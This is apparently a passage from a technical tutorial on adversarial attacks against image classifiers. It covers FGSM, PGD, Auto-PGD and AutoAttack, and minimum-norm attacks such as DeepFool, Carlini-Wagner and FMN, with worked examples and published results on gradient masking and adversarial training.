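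They also compared the directions of the two attacks using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.13 for the standard network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. If both attacks changed every number by the full budget, a similarity of 0.13 would mean that they moved about 56% of the numbers in the same direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Low similarity alone doesn't prove that the single step's direction was bad, because an image can have many unrelated adversarial perturbations.

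A further experiment is more telling. Tramèr and colleagues spent half the budget on a random step, computed the gradient at the new point, and spent the other half on a signed step. On a linear classifier this would be wasteful, since the random half would contribute nothing on average. On all five ImageNet networks it raised the error rate:

| Network | Single step from the image | Random half-step, then a signed half-step |
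|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% |

The gradient a short distance from the image therefore worked better for the attack than the gradient at the image itself. Against the adversarially trained Inception v3, even another network's gradient worked better. Steps computed on Inception v4 produced an error rate of 36.3%, compared with 26.6% for steps computed on the attacked network itself.

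Tramèr and colleagues explain that training on single-step examples can reduce the loss in two ways. The network can become robust, or its loss can curve so sharply around each image that a linear approximation misleads the attacker. The second outcome is a case of gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail because the model's gradients are uninformative, even though adversarial examples exist. This can happen without the gradient vanishing. In the adversarially trained Inception v3, the gradient was larger on average than in the standard network (0.17 against 0.10).

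*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes another way such training can make FGSM an unreliable test. Networks trained on FGSM images classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. The paper's explanation is that a step computed from the correct label changes the image in a simple, predictable way, which the network can learn to recognise. It therefore advises against measuring robustness with FGSM or any other attack that uses the correct label in this way.

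In standard networks too, a larger step does not always make the attack stronger. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran FGSM on 50,000 ImageNet images with steps from 2 to 128 brightness levels out of 255. The smallest step halved the network's accuracy. Accuracy then stayed at about the same level up to a step of 32, and fell slowly to almost zero at 128. Kurakin and colleagues attribute the final decline to the larger steps destroying the image, so that even people can no longer recognise it. Small step size cannot explain the earlier plateau, because if the direction had been right, a step 16 times longer should have fooled the network on many more images.

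### How much larger than necessary?

In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared FGSM with their own attack, DeepFool, which recomputes its direction at each step and looks for a small perturbation for each image. They knew of no general rule for choosing FGSM's ε, so for each network they used the smallest value that made the network misclassify 90% of the images, and applied it to every image. The table gives the average ratio of perturbation size to image size for each attack, with both sizes measured in the same norm.

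| Network and dataset | L2, DeepFool | L2, FGSM | L∞, DeepFool | L∞, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | not reported | not reported |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | not reported | not reported |

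For LeNet on MNIST, the FGSM perturbation was on average as large in norm as the image. For GoogLeNet, its norm was about 25 times that of DeepFool's perturbation.

FGSM is at a disadvantage in the L2 comparison because it is built for L∞. It changes even pixels that hardly matter by the full ε, which adds to the perturbation's L2 length but does little to fool the classifier. The L∞ comparison is fairer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used an L∞ version of DeepFool for it, and FGSM's perturbations were 1.9 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's in L∞ length.

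Some of that remaining gap comes from using one ε for every image. Suppose ten images have minimal L∞ distances of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10 under a linear classifier. An attack that finds each minimum has an average perturbation size of 0.055. The smallest single ε that fools the classifier on nine of the ten is 0.09, about 1.6 times as much, even though FGSM's direction is optimal for every image. The published comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of poor directions. For the ImageNet networks, the choice of norm also affects the gap.

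On some datasets, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not get FGSM to fool the network on every image, even with a very large ε, which suggests that the direction of the perturbation was sometimes wrong. The curved example shows how this can happen. Goodfellow and colleagues claim that almost any large enough ε works, but only if the direction is correct, so the example also limits where their claim applies.

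Oversized perturbations also hurt training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained four of the networks for five more epochs on perturbed images. The Network in Network's test error on CIFAR-10 fell from 11.5% to 11.2% with DeepFool's images but rose to 21.2% with FGSM's. They suspected that the FGSM perturbations were too large, and supported this by showing that multiplying DeepFool's perturbations by 2 and 3 made the retrained network less robust. On MNIST, a perturbation magnified this way can turn a 1 into something that looks like a 7, so the network learns from a wrong label. These results don't contradict those of Goodfellow and colleagues, who saw test error on MNIST fall from 0.94% to 0.84%, because they trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM images.

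### Searching for ε along one gradient

An attacker can correct the perturbation's size without computing another gradient. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), a software library of attacks, implemented FGSM as a search that computes the signed gradient once, then looks for the smallest ε at which that direction produces a wrong answer. Each trial only requires running the network on one more image. In the linear example, the search returns 5/7, the true minimal L∞ distance. For the ten images above, it returns ten different values, averaging 0.055.

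*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) attacks detected adversarial examples a second time, searching along one FGSM direction for a step size that changes their labels. Kim and colleagues used this kind of search to prevent the collapse they had observed in training. They checked several evenly spaced points along the step and trained on the nearest one that fooled the network, or on the full-step example if none did. The networks avoided the collapse, and Kim and colleagues concluded that the step's fixed size, not its direction, had caused it.

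The search method can affect which ε the attacker finds. *Binary Iterative Method for Non-targeted Adversarial Attack* (2026) proposes repeatedly halving the range of possible ε values, which takes about six trials for 64 candidates, while trying them in order takes up to 64. Halving works if the label changes once along the direction and stays changed. But if the score is 1 − 3ε + 2ε², the label is wrong only between ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, so an attacker who first tests ε = 1.2 sees a correct label and may conclude that no smaller step works either. Trying small steps first would find the boundary at 0.5, as long as the steps are close enough together not to skip that range.

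A search along a single line cannot correct the line's direction. On the curved example, it fails at every ε. Even when the search succeeds, it can overestimate the smallest perturbation. If the last term of that example's score is 0.3x₂² instead of x₂², the signed step first reaches the boundary at ε ≈ 1.67, so the search returns this value as the minimum, although the true minimal L∞ distance is about 0.99.

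## What does repeating the perturbation in small steps gain?

FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, whereas an iterative attack can correct its direction after every small step. Kurakin and colleagues introduced the simplest version, the basic iterative method, in 2016. The best-known version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* used a year later for both attacks and training. The two methods share an update rule, but PGD usually starts from a random point.

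With an L∞ budget of ε, an attacker runs PGD as follows:

1. Choose a starting perturbation δ. The basic iterative method starts from zero, while PGD usually gives each entry a random value between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current input, x + δ.
3. Raise each entry of δ by α where the gradient is positive, and lower it by α where the gradient is negative. The step size α is usually well below ε.
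4. Project δ back into the budget, so that an entry above ε becomes ε and an entry below −ε becomes −ε. Clip any pixel that has left the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.
6. Optionally, restart from another random point. The attack succeeds if any run fools the model.

As a formula, steps 2 to 4 are

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ)), −ε, ε).

(The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

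Suppose a pixel has the value 120, the budget is 8 brightness levels and the step size is 2. If the run starts from zero perturbation and the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The next step would take it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient then turns negative, the pixel moves back to 126. FGSM would have moved it to 128 in one step and left it there. Under an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient rather than its sign, and projects by shrinking δ to length ε whenever it is longer.

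Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of one brightness level and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. This gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 steps for a budget of 16. They chose the rule by judgement, to allow enough steps to reach the edge of the budget while keeping the computation manageable. With 20 steps and a budget of 16, a pixel can take at most two steps in the opposite direction and still reach the edge.

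### The curved example again

FGSM failed at every step length on the curved classifier of the previous section, f(x) = 1 − x₁ − 0.1x₂ + x₂². The attacker starts at (0, 0) and wants to lower the score. With a budget of 1.25 and signed steps of 0.25, the basic iterative method takes this path:

| Perturbation | Score | Slope in x₂ | Next move in x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | −0.1 | up |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.7875 | 0.4 | down |
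| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | −0.1 | up |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.2875 | 0.4 | down |
| (1, 0) | 0 | −0.1 | up |
| (1.25, 0.25) | −0.2125 | 0.4 | down |

The slope in x₁ is always −1, so every step raises x₁. The first step goes in the same direction as FGSM, but at (0.25, 0.25) the x₂² term reverses the slope in x₂, so the next step lowers x₂. The attack never settles on the best value of x₂, which is 0.05, but it keeps x₂ small enough that the x₂² term doesn't cancel the progress from raising x₁. The fifth step changes the label. With the same budget, FGSM ended at a score of 1.1875.

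The successful perturbation has an L∞ size of 1.25, while the true minimum is 0.9975, at (0.9975, 0.05). With steps of 0.1, the attack first crosses the boundary at (1.1, 0.1), which has size 1.1. (Both paths touch the boundary at (1, 0), so if a tie counts as success, they both find a perturbation of size 1, which is still above the minimum.) Smaller steps help here because the path happens to lead almost straight to the nearest point of the boundary, which may not be true for a more complicated classifier. Repetition corrects the direction of a perturbation, but the attacker still sets its size through the budget. PGD is designed to increase the loss, so with a budget of 3 it would continue past the boundary until x₁ reached 3, unless the attacker stopped it at the first wrong label.

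### One step against many

The classic comparisons date from 2016 and 2017. Their networks are long out of date, but the experiments are still informative because they varied the number of steps while keeping the budget fixed.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* attacked Inception v3, an ordinarily trained ImageNet classifier that labelled about 78% of clean images correctly. The table gives its accuracy under two attacks that both push an image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

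| Budget, in brightness levels | Accuracy after one step | Accuracy after many steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 27.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 29.5% | 0.7% |

Making the perturbation budget eight times as large barely improves a single-step attack, but it lets the iterative attack fool the network on nearly every image. At the largest budget, the iterative attack requires computing 20 gradients.

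Repetition gained less when the attack raised the loss on the correct class than when it targeted the least likely class. On 1,000 images with a budget of 16, FGSM caused an error rate of 65% and the basic iterative method 78%, while the iterative attack on the least likely class reached 100% after rounding. Kurakin and colleagues had originally chosen the least likely class because ImageNet has many similar classes, and they wanted more interesting mistakes than confusing one breed of sled dog with another. In their own tests, the basic iterative method beat FGSM for budgets below 48 levels but did not improve with larger ones.

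Even one extra gradient can raise the error rate substantially. Tramèr and colleagues split a perturbation budget of 16/256 into two steps, both towards the least likely class. Compared with a single step, this raised Inception v4's error rate from 60.2% to 78.5% and Inception v3's from 69.6% to 86.3%.

The gains are smaller but still important against networks trained on PGD examples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* trained such a network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps. Testing only with FGSM would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

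The same work tested the effect of restarts on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The strongest attack caused more than twice as many errors as FGSM, but used 2,000 times as many gradients. On a network with ordinary training, the extra gradients would have been unnecessary for most images, because FGSM alone reduced its accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

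To test whether a better gradient attack could do much more damage, the researchers ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, roughly perpendicular to one another, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better perturbations than PGD.

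This evidence is weaker than the number of restarts makes it seem, because every run used the same loss and the same kind of fixed step. Agreement among the runs could not reveal a fault they all shared, and later work on step sizes and losses found such faults.

### Networks that withstand one step but not many

The gap between single-step and iterative attacks is largest for networks trained on single-step examples. Some of these networks even classify FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, apparently because the perturbation reveals the correct label. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* calls this label leaking and reports that an Inception v3 network trained on FGSM images reached 76.6% accuracy on clean images and 88.7% on FGSM images with a budget of 8. The effect disappeared when the attack used the least likely class instead of the correct one, and also when the attack was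 iterative.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this explanation, because label leaking occurred even when the attack did not use the true labels. It reports a slightly negative correlation, for some small budgets, between the gradients at a clean image and at its FGSM version. It suggests this as another cause, since a step along the first gradient could then lower the loss.

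Preventing the leak did not make the network robust to iterative attacks. Inception v3 trained on least-likely-class steps classified 74.5% of single-step images correctly at a budget of 8, compared with 27.2% for the standard network. Its accuracy against the iterative version of the same attack was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for the standard network. Against the basic iterative method, its accuracy was 23.5%, slightly below the standard network's 26.4%.

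Tramèr and colleagues attributed this to gradient masking. If training has made the network's gradient misleading, perturbations computed from that gradient should be weak even against other networks, and they were weaker. Inception v4 had an error rate of 39.2% on single-step examples made on the standard Inception v3, but 31.1% on those made on the adversarially trained version. A network that had only learned to recognise FGSM's pattern would not have produced weaker examples.

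Masking can also weaken the first step of an iterative attack. Against the adversarially trained Inception v3, two gradient steps caused an error rate of 58.3%, while a random half-step followed by one gradient step caused 64.8%. The gradient at the image was therefore a worse direction for the first step than a random one. Two gradient steps were the stronger attack on the other four networks.

A random first step did not make training reliable either. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on examples made with such a step. The network correctly classified more than 90% of examples of this kind, but only 18.0% of those made by PGD with 20 steps.

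### Can single-step training be made reliable?

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, argued that it can. They called the sudden collapse described in the previous section catastrophic overfitting, and avoided it on CIFAR-10 by starting FGSM from a random point anywhere within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues had only moved each pixel up or down at random by a fixed amount. The table gives results for a budget of 8/255, tested with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts.

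| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 minutes |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
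| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

Clean accuracy does not reveal the failure, since the two networks with no robustness have some of the highest values in the table. To check that the robustness of successful networks was real, Wong and colleagues applied exact verification to small MNIST networks. At a budget of 0.1, they proved 96.8% of test images safe for the network trained with FGSM and a random start, and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD. Gradient masking cannot explain this result, because verification covers every perturbation within the budget.

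Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the training examples more varied. FGSM moves each pixel by the full budget or, if its gradient is zero, not at all, whereas a random start also produces values in between. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this idea by changing PGD so that every pixel moved by exactly the full budget, up or down. If variety were essential, the resulting network should have been less robust, but its accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. Robustness depended instead on finding a damaging combination of increases and decreases, which PGD does by taking repeated steps.

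They proposed that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter, and a linear approximation is usually better over a shorter distance. With a budget of 8 levels, FGSM moves every pixel by 8. A random start followed by a step of 10 often leaves pixels inside the budget, so the root-mean-square change across all pixels is about 7.1. To test this explanation, they removed the randomness and reduced FGSM's step to 7. With training stopped before any collapse, accuracy under PGD was 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start and well above the 36.4% with a full FGSM step.

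This also explains why the remedy has limits. Without early stopping, plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 worked up to a budget of 6/255. A random start extended that to 9/255, but at 10/255, accuracy under PGD was again 0%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also recorded the collapse in one network, around the 23rd epoch. Its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while its accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradient at each image and the gradient at a random point within the budget, which is 1 if the network is linear within the budget. The similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single epoch.

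The collapse can occur even in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, the small patterns that such a layer detects in an image. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. Setting its weights to zero raised the similarity from 0.08 to 0.71, about what it had been before the collapse. In deep networks, the researchers could not identify individual filters that caused the collapse.

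Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss when the two gradients point in different directions. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at a budget of 32/255, but it made FGSM training about three times slower, which removes much of the reason for using a single step. If each gradient counts as one forward and backward pass, FGSM training needs two passes per batch and seven-step PGD training needs eight. FGSM training with GradAlign takes about as long as six.

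*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead attributes the success of single-step training to the ability to recover from a collapse. In its experiment, networks trained with plain FGSM, without a random start, received a few batches of PGD examples whenever overfitting appeared. They collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust. Training with a random start but no PGD batches collapsed after about 15,000 batches. These results are compatible with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's account, since a few batches of PGD examples would penalise a network for the misleading gradients that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured.

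Later work confirmed that a random start mostly delays the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it moved the collapse from about the 20th epoch to the 70th. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) avoided the collapse with a step of only 4/255, or with larger steps whose starting point depended on the image.

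On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with plain FGSM training at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. At 6/255, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM training did not, the reverse of what happened on CIFAR-10. They did not repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so the reversal may be due to chance. Still, a training recipe that works for one dataset and budget can fail for another. Accuracy under FGSM will not reveal the failure, so a defender who trains with a single-step attack needs to test with an iterative one.

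### Costs and cycles

Each step of PGD requires a new gradient, so an attack with N steps takes about N times as much computation as FGSM. Adversarial training repeats this computation for every batch. "Free" adversarial training, which Wong and colleagues compared with their own method, reduces it by using a single backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation.

Testing can also take a lot of computation. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, note that researchers commonly recommend at least 1,000 steps per image. By their estimate, testing a classifier on ImageNet this way takes as many forward and backward passes as 100 epochs of training.

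Most of those steps are unnecessary. Doldo and colleagues tested PGD on 12 adversarially trained networks. When the attack succeeded, the median number of steps it needed was three for 11 of the networks and two for the other. Several popular software libraries ran the remaining steps anyway because they did not check for success along the way.

PGD takes more computation on images where it fails, because it uses all its steps on them. It often revisits the same points during those steps. In the curved example, a budget of 0.9 is below the minimal distance of 0.9975, so no attack can succeed. Steps of 0.25 lead to (0.75, 0.25). The next step would raise x₁ to 1, but the projection returns it to 0.9. The attack then alternates between (0.9, 0), where the score is 0.1, and (0.9, 0.25), where it is 0.1375.

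If an iterative attack uses a fixed step size and no memory of earlier gradients, its next point depends only on the current one, so once it returns to an earlier point it will repeat the same loop forever. Doldo and colleagues therefore stored a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and stopped the attack when one recurred. The robust accuracy was exactly the same as with 1,000 steps. On most of the ImageNet networks, the number of steps fell by about 90%, and the largest reduction on any network was 96%. Attacks on two CIFAR-100 networks rarely cycled, so the number of steps there fell by less than 2%.

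Stopping early gives the same result as PGD even when that result is wrong. If the budget in the curved example is 0.998, a successful perturbation exists at (0.998, 0.05), where the score is −0.0005. With steps of 0.25, the attack misses this perturbation because it alternates between x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 0.25, where the scores are 0.002 and 0.0395. More steps would not help, but a smaller step size would.

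### Automatic step sizes and AutoAttack

A defender who picks a poor step size can make a network look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that chooses its own step size, so the user sets only the number of steps. Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the perturbation budget to explore widely, and halves the step when progress stalls.

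With 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the highest loss has not risen since. After halving, it resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. Each update also carries over part of the previous move, which is called momentum.

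If we leave out momentum and start from a step of 0.25, the halving rule would let the attack with a budget of 0.998 succeed. Only half of the steps in the loop improve the score, so the attack halves its step to 0.125 and resumes from (0.998, 0). The next point, (0.998, 0.125), is still on the wrong side of the boundary, and the attack enters a new loop. After another halving, it reaches (0.998, 0.0625), where the score is about −0.0003 and the attack succeeds.

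Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, which used three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 networks, but the average gain was small. The most consistently strong fixed-step version reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84%, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00%.

Changing the loss made a bigger difference. The gradient of cross-entropy can vanish when a network is extremely confident. If the three scores in the pig example were 600, 400 and 100 instead of 6, 4 and 1, the label would be the same, but the probability of "pig" would be so close to 1 that a computer would normally round it to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss would then be zero, so the attack would have no direction to step in. Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient had vanished in this way in one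 CIFAR-10 network. Dividing the scores by a constant, which doesn't change any label, restored the gradient and made PGD far more effective.

They therefore proposed a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (logits are the scores before softmax):

DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

For scores of 6, 4 and 1, the loss is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4, and it stays at −0.4 if every score is multiplied by 100. The loss is positive only when the network gives the wrong label. With this loss, the average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD fell to 48.53%, more than five percentage points below the result with cross-entropy. For these networks, the choice of loss mattered more than the rule for the step size.

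Doldo and colleagues question whether Auto-PGD improves on fixed-step PGD. They ran both attacks with cross-entropy on seven CIFAR networks, and fixed-step PGD gave the lower robust accuracy on five. On four of those, the difference was between 7 and 12 percentage points. These gaps are hard to reconcile with Croce and Hein's measurements, which showed an average difference of less than one point in Auto-PGD's favour. The step-size rule alone seems unlikely to explain the gaps, so the two studies probably differed in some other part of the set-up. Until someone identifies that difference, running both attacks is safer than relying on either one.

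Croce and Hein did not want to rely on a single attack either. Their test suite, AutoAttack, combines four:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which tries to cause any wrong label.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, which aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation and also aims at nine classes.
- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries and needs no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it.

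An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. The gradient-based attacks use 100 steps per run, and the two versions of Auto-PGD alone can require 1,000 gradients for one image. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, using the same settings for all of them. In all but two cases, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the difference was more than ten percentage points.

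## How are the smallest perturbations found, and how close do the searches come?

PGD searches for the most damaging perturbation within a budget the attacker sets. A minimum-norm attack must also find how large the perturbation has to be. Most of these attacks were designed to improve on an earlier one that was too slow or stopped too far from the minimum.

### A penalty search with L-BFGS

Szegedy's group replaced the label condition with a penalty and minimised the resulting objective with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method that estimates curvature from recent gradients. The version they used also keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner describe the attacker as choosing each new value of the constant c by bisection or a similar search, then solving the whole problem again. This repetition made the method slow even on small networks.

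### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did away with the penalty. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image, moves to the nearest point of that linear classifier's boundary, and repeats. With two classes and the L2 norm, the update is

x ← x − f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂².

If the classifier really is linear, one update gives the exact minimum. A network's boundary is usually somewhere else, so the attacker computes a new gradient at the new point and updates again. With more than two classes, the attack runs as follows:

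1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the score of every class and the gradient of each score.
3. For each wrong class, divide its score gap to the original class by the L2 length of the difference between the two gradients. The result estimates the distance to that class.
4. Pick the class with the smallest estimate, and move that far straight towards its estimated boundary.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes.
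6. Lengthen the total perturbation by 2%, to make sure it crosses the boundary.

Each DeepFool step needs one gradient per class, so ten for CIFAR-10, but the attack usually takes only a few steps. On the small MNIST network where L-BFGS took more than 4 seconds per image, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds. Its perturbations were also smaller, averaging 20% of the image's L2 length, compared with 25% for L-BFGS. On a larger CIFAR-10 network the perturbations were nearly equal in size, at 2.3% and 2.4%, but DeepFool took about 1 second and L-BFGS more than 50.

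The L∞ version moves every pixel by |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖₁ in the direction of the gradient's sign. With two classes, its first step is therefore an FGSM step with a size estimated separately for each image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and may not reach the smallest perturbation. Each step heads for the boundary point that seems nearest to the current image, not to the original one, and the attack never reconsiders earlier steps. It also stops as soon as the label changes. A curved classifier shows how much this can matter:

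f(x) = 1 − 0.5x₁ − 0.1x₂ − x₂².

The attacker starts at (0, 0), where the score is 1, and wants to bring it to zero or below. The gradient there is (−0.5, −0.1), so near the start, increasing x₁ lowers the score five times as fast as increasing x₂. DeepFool moves to (1.92, 0.38), a perturbation of length 1.96, and stops because the score is now −0.15. But the x₂² term means that x₂ lowers the score much faster further out, and the nearest boundary point is at about (0.24, 0.89), only 0.92 from the start.

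### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty and used much more computation to find smaller perturbations. They tested seven losses on MNIST. With a randomly chosen target class, the perturbations had an average L2 length of 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with a margin loss. The margin loss is the highest score of any other class minus the target's score, or zero if the target is already ahead. Computing the same margin from softmax probabilities instead of scores made the attack fail on more than half of the images.

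They attribute this to how the target's probability changes during the attack. Near the original image, the probability is almost zero and barely responds to small changes, so the loss needs an enormous weight before the attack can move the image. For one loss based on that probability, the average weight was a million. Once the image has moved a little, the probability responds far more strongly, and the same weight is then so large that the perturbation's size no longer affects the attack. Scores, by contrast, change almost linearly on the way to an adversarial example, so a single weight can work throughout.

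The attacker still has to find that weight. In the curved example, with the squared L2 length as the size term, a weight of 0.9 on the score leaves the score at 0.64 and the attack fails. With any weight above about 0.95, the best solution is the true minimum. In a real network, too large a weight makes the early steps greedy, so Carlini and Wagner use binary search to look for the smallest weight that succeeds.

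To keep pixels valid, they write each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimise w. Clipping the pixels instead can interfere with optimisers that carry over part of earlier steps. To reduce the risk of stopping at a poor local minimum, the attack also starts from several random points near the image. (A further setting pushes the result past the boundary, and an attacker who wants the minimum sets it to zero.)

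The tests of the different losses used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 gradients for one image and one target. Much of this was a precaution, since in 92% of cases the optimiser came within 5% of its best result in the first 1,000 steps. Even so, 20 rounds of 1,000 steps each would need 20,000 gradients.

### Adjusting the radius: DDN and FMN

Decoupled direction and norm (DDN), which Jérôme Rony and colleagues introduced in 2019, needs no penalty weight. It takes a gradient step to choose the perturbation's direction, then rescales the perturbation to a radius ε. If the result fools the model, the attack shrinks ε; otherwise it enlarges ε. A single run can therefore search for direction and size together.

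DDN works only for L2. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extends the idea to L0, L1 and L∞. DDN always stretches the perturbation to exactly ε, which hinders the search under other norms, while FMN only shortens perturbations that are too long. FMN also uses the margin instead of cross-entropy, and estimates the first radius from the gradient:

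1. Start with no perturbation and a radius of zero.
2. Compute the margin at the current image, and its gradient.
3. If no perturbation has succeeded yet, set ε to the current perturbation's size plus the estimated distance to the boundary, which is the margin divided by the gradient's dual norm.
4. If the current image fools the model, save the perturbation if it is the smallest so far, and reduce ε by a small percentage.
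5. If the current image fails but an earlier one succeeded, increase ε by a small percentage.
6. Take a gradient step that lowers the margin, project the perturbation back to size ε if it is larger, and clip invalid pixels.
7. Make the gradient step and the percentage smaller, and repeat from step 2. After a set number of rounds, return the smallest successful perturbation.

On the curved example, with gradient steps of 0.5 and radius changes of 20%, FMN's third perturbation succeeds with length 1.39. The attack then reduces the length to 1.11, which still works, and to 0.89, which fails because it is below the true minimum. It succeeds again at 1.06. As the changes get smaller, the search settles near 0.92. DeepFool stopped after its first success, but FMN tries a smaller perturbation after each one.

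Every round takes one gradient, so 1,000 rounds take 1,000 gradients, but FMN often came within 10% of its final result much sooner. On three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, this took 14 to 22 queries on average under L∞. Under L2, FMN took 7 to 28 queries, DDN took 4 to 20, and Carlini and Wagner's attack took 33 to 67.

FMN's largest gains in accuracy were under L1. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, its median distance was 3.04, compared with 3.75 for the best other attack. Under L2, the median distances were much closer together, at 0.61 for FMN, 0.64 for DDN and 0.67 for Carlini and Wagner.

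These medians come from running each attack many times per image with different settings or starting points and keeping the best result. When each attack used one setting for the whole dataset, the median L0 distance on a robust MNIST network rose from 9 pixels to 33 for FMN and from 8 to 152 for the best competing attack. The distance found by a single untuned run can therefore be several times too large.

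### σ-zero and the problem of counting

L0 is hard for gradient attacks to minimise because it counts changed values, and a count does not vary smoothly. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) replaces the count with the sum of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ) over all values, where δᵢ is the change to value i and σ is 0.001. A change of 0.5 then counts as 0.996, a change of 0.01 as 0.09, and no change as 0. The attack minimises this sum, divided by the number of values, plus a margin loss that drops to zero when the label changes.

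The approximation alone leads to tiny changes in every value, but L0 is smallest when few values change. After each step, σ-zero therefore resets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the image fools the model, and falls while it does not. FMN similarly shrinks its radius when the image fools the model and grows it when the image does not.

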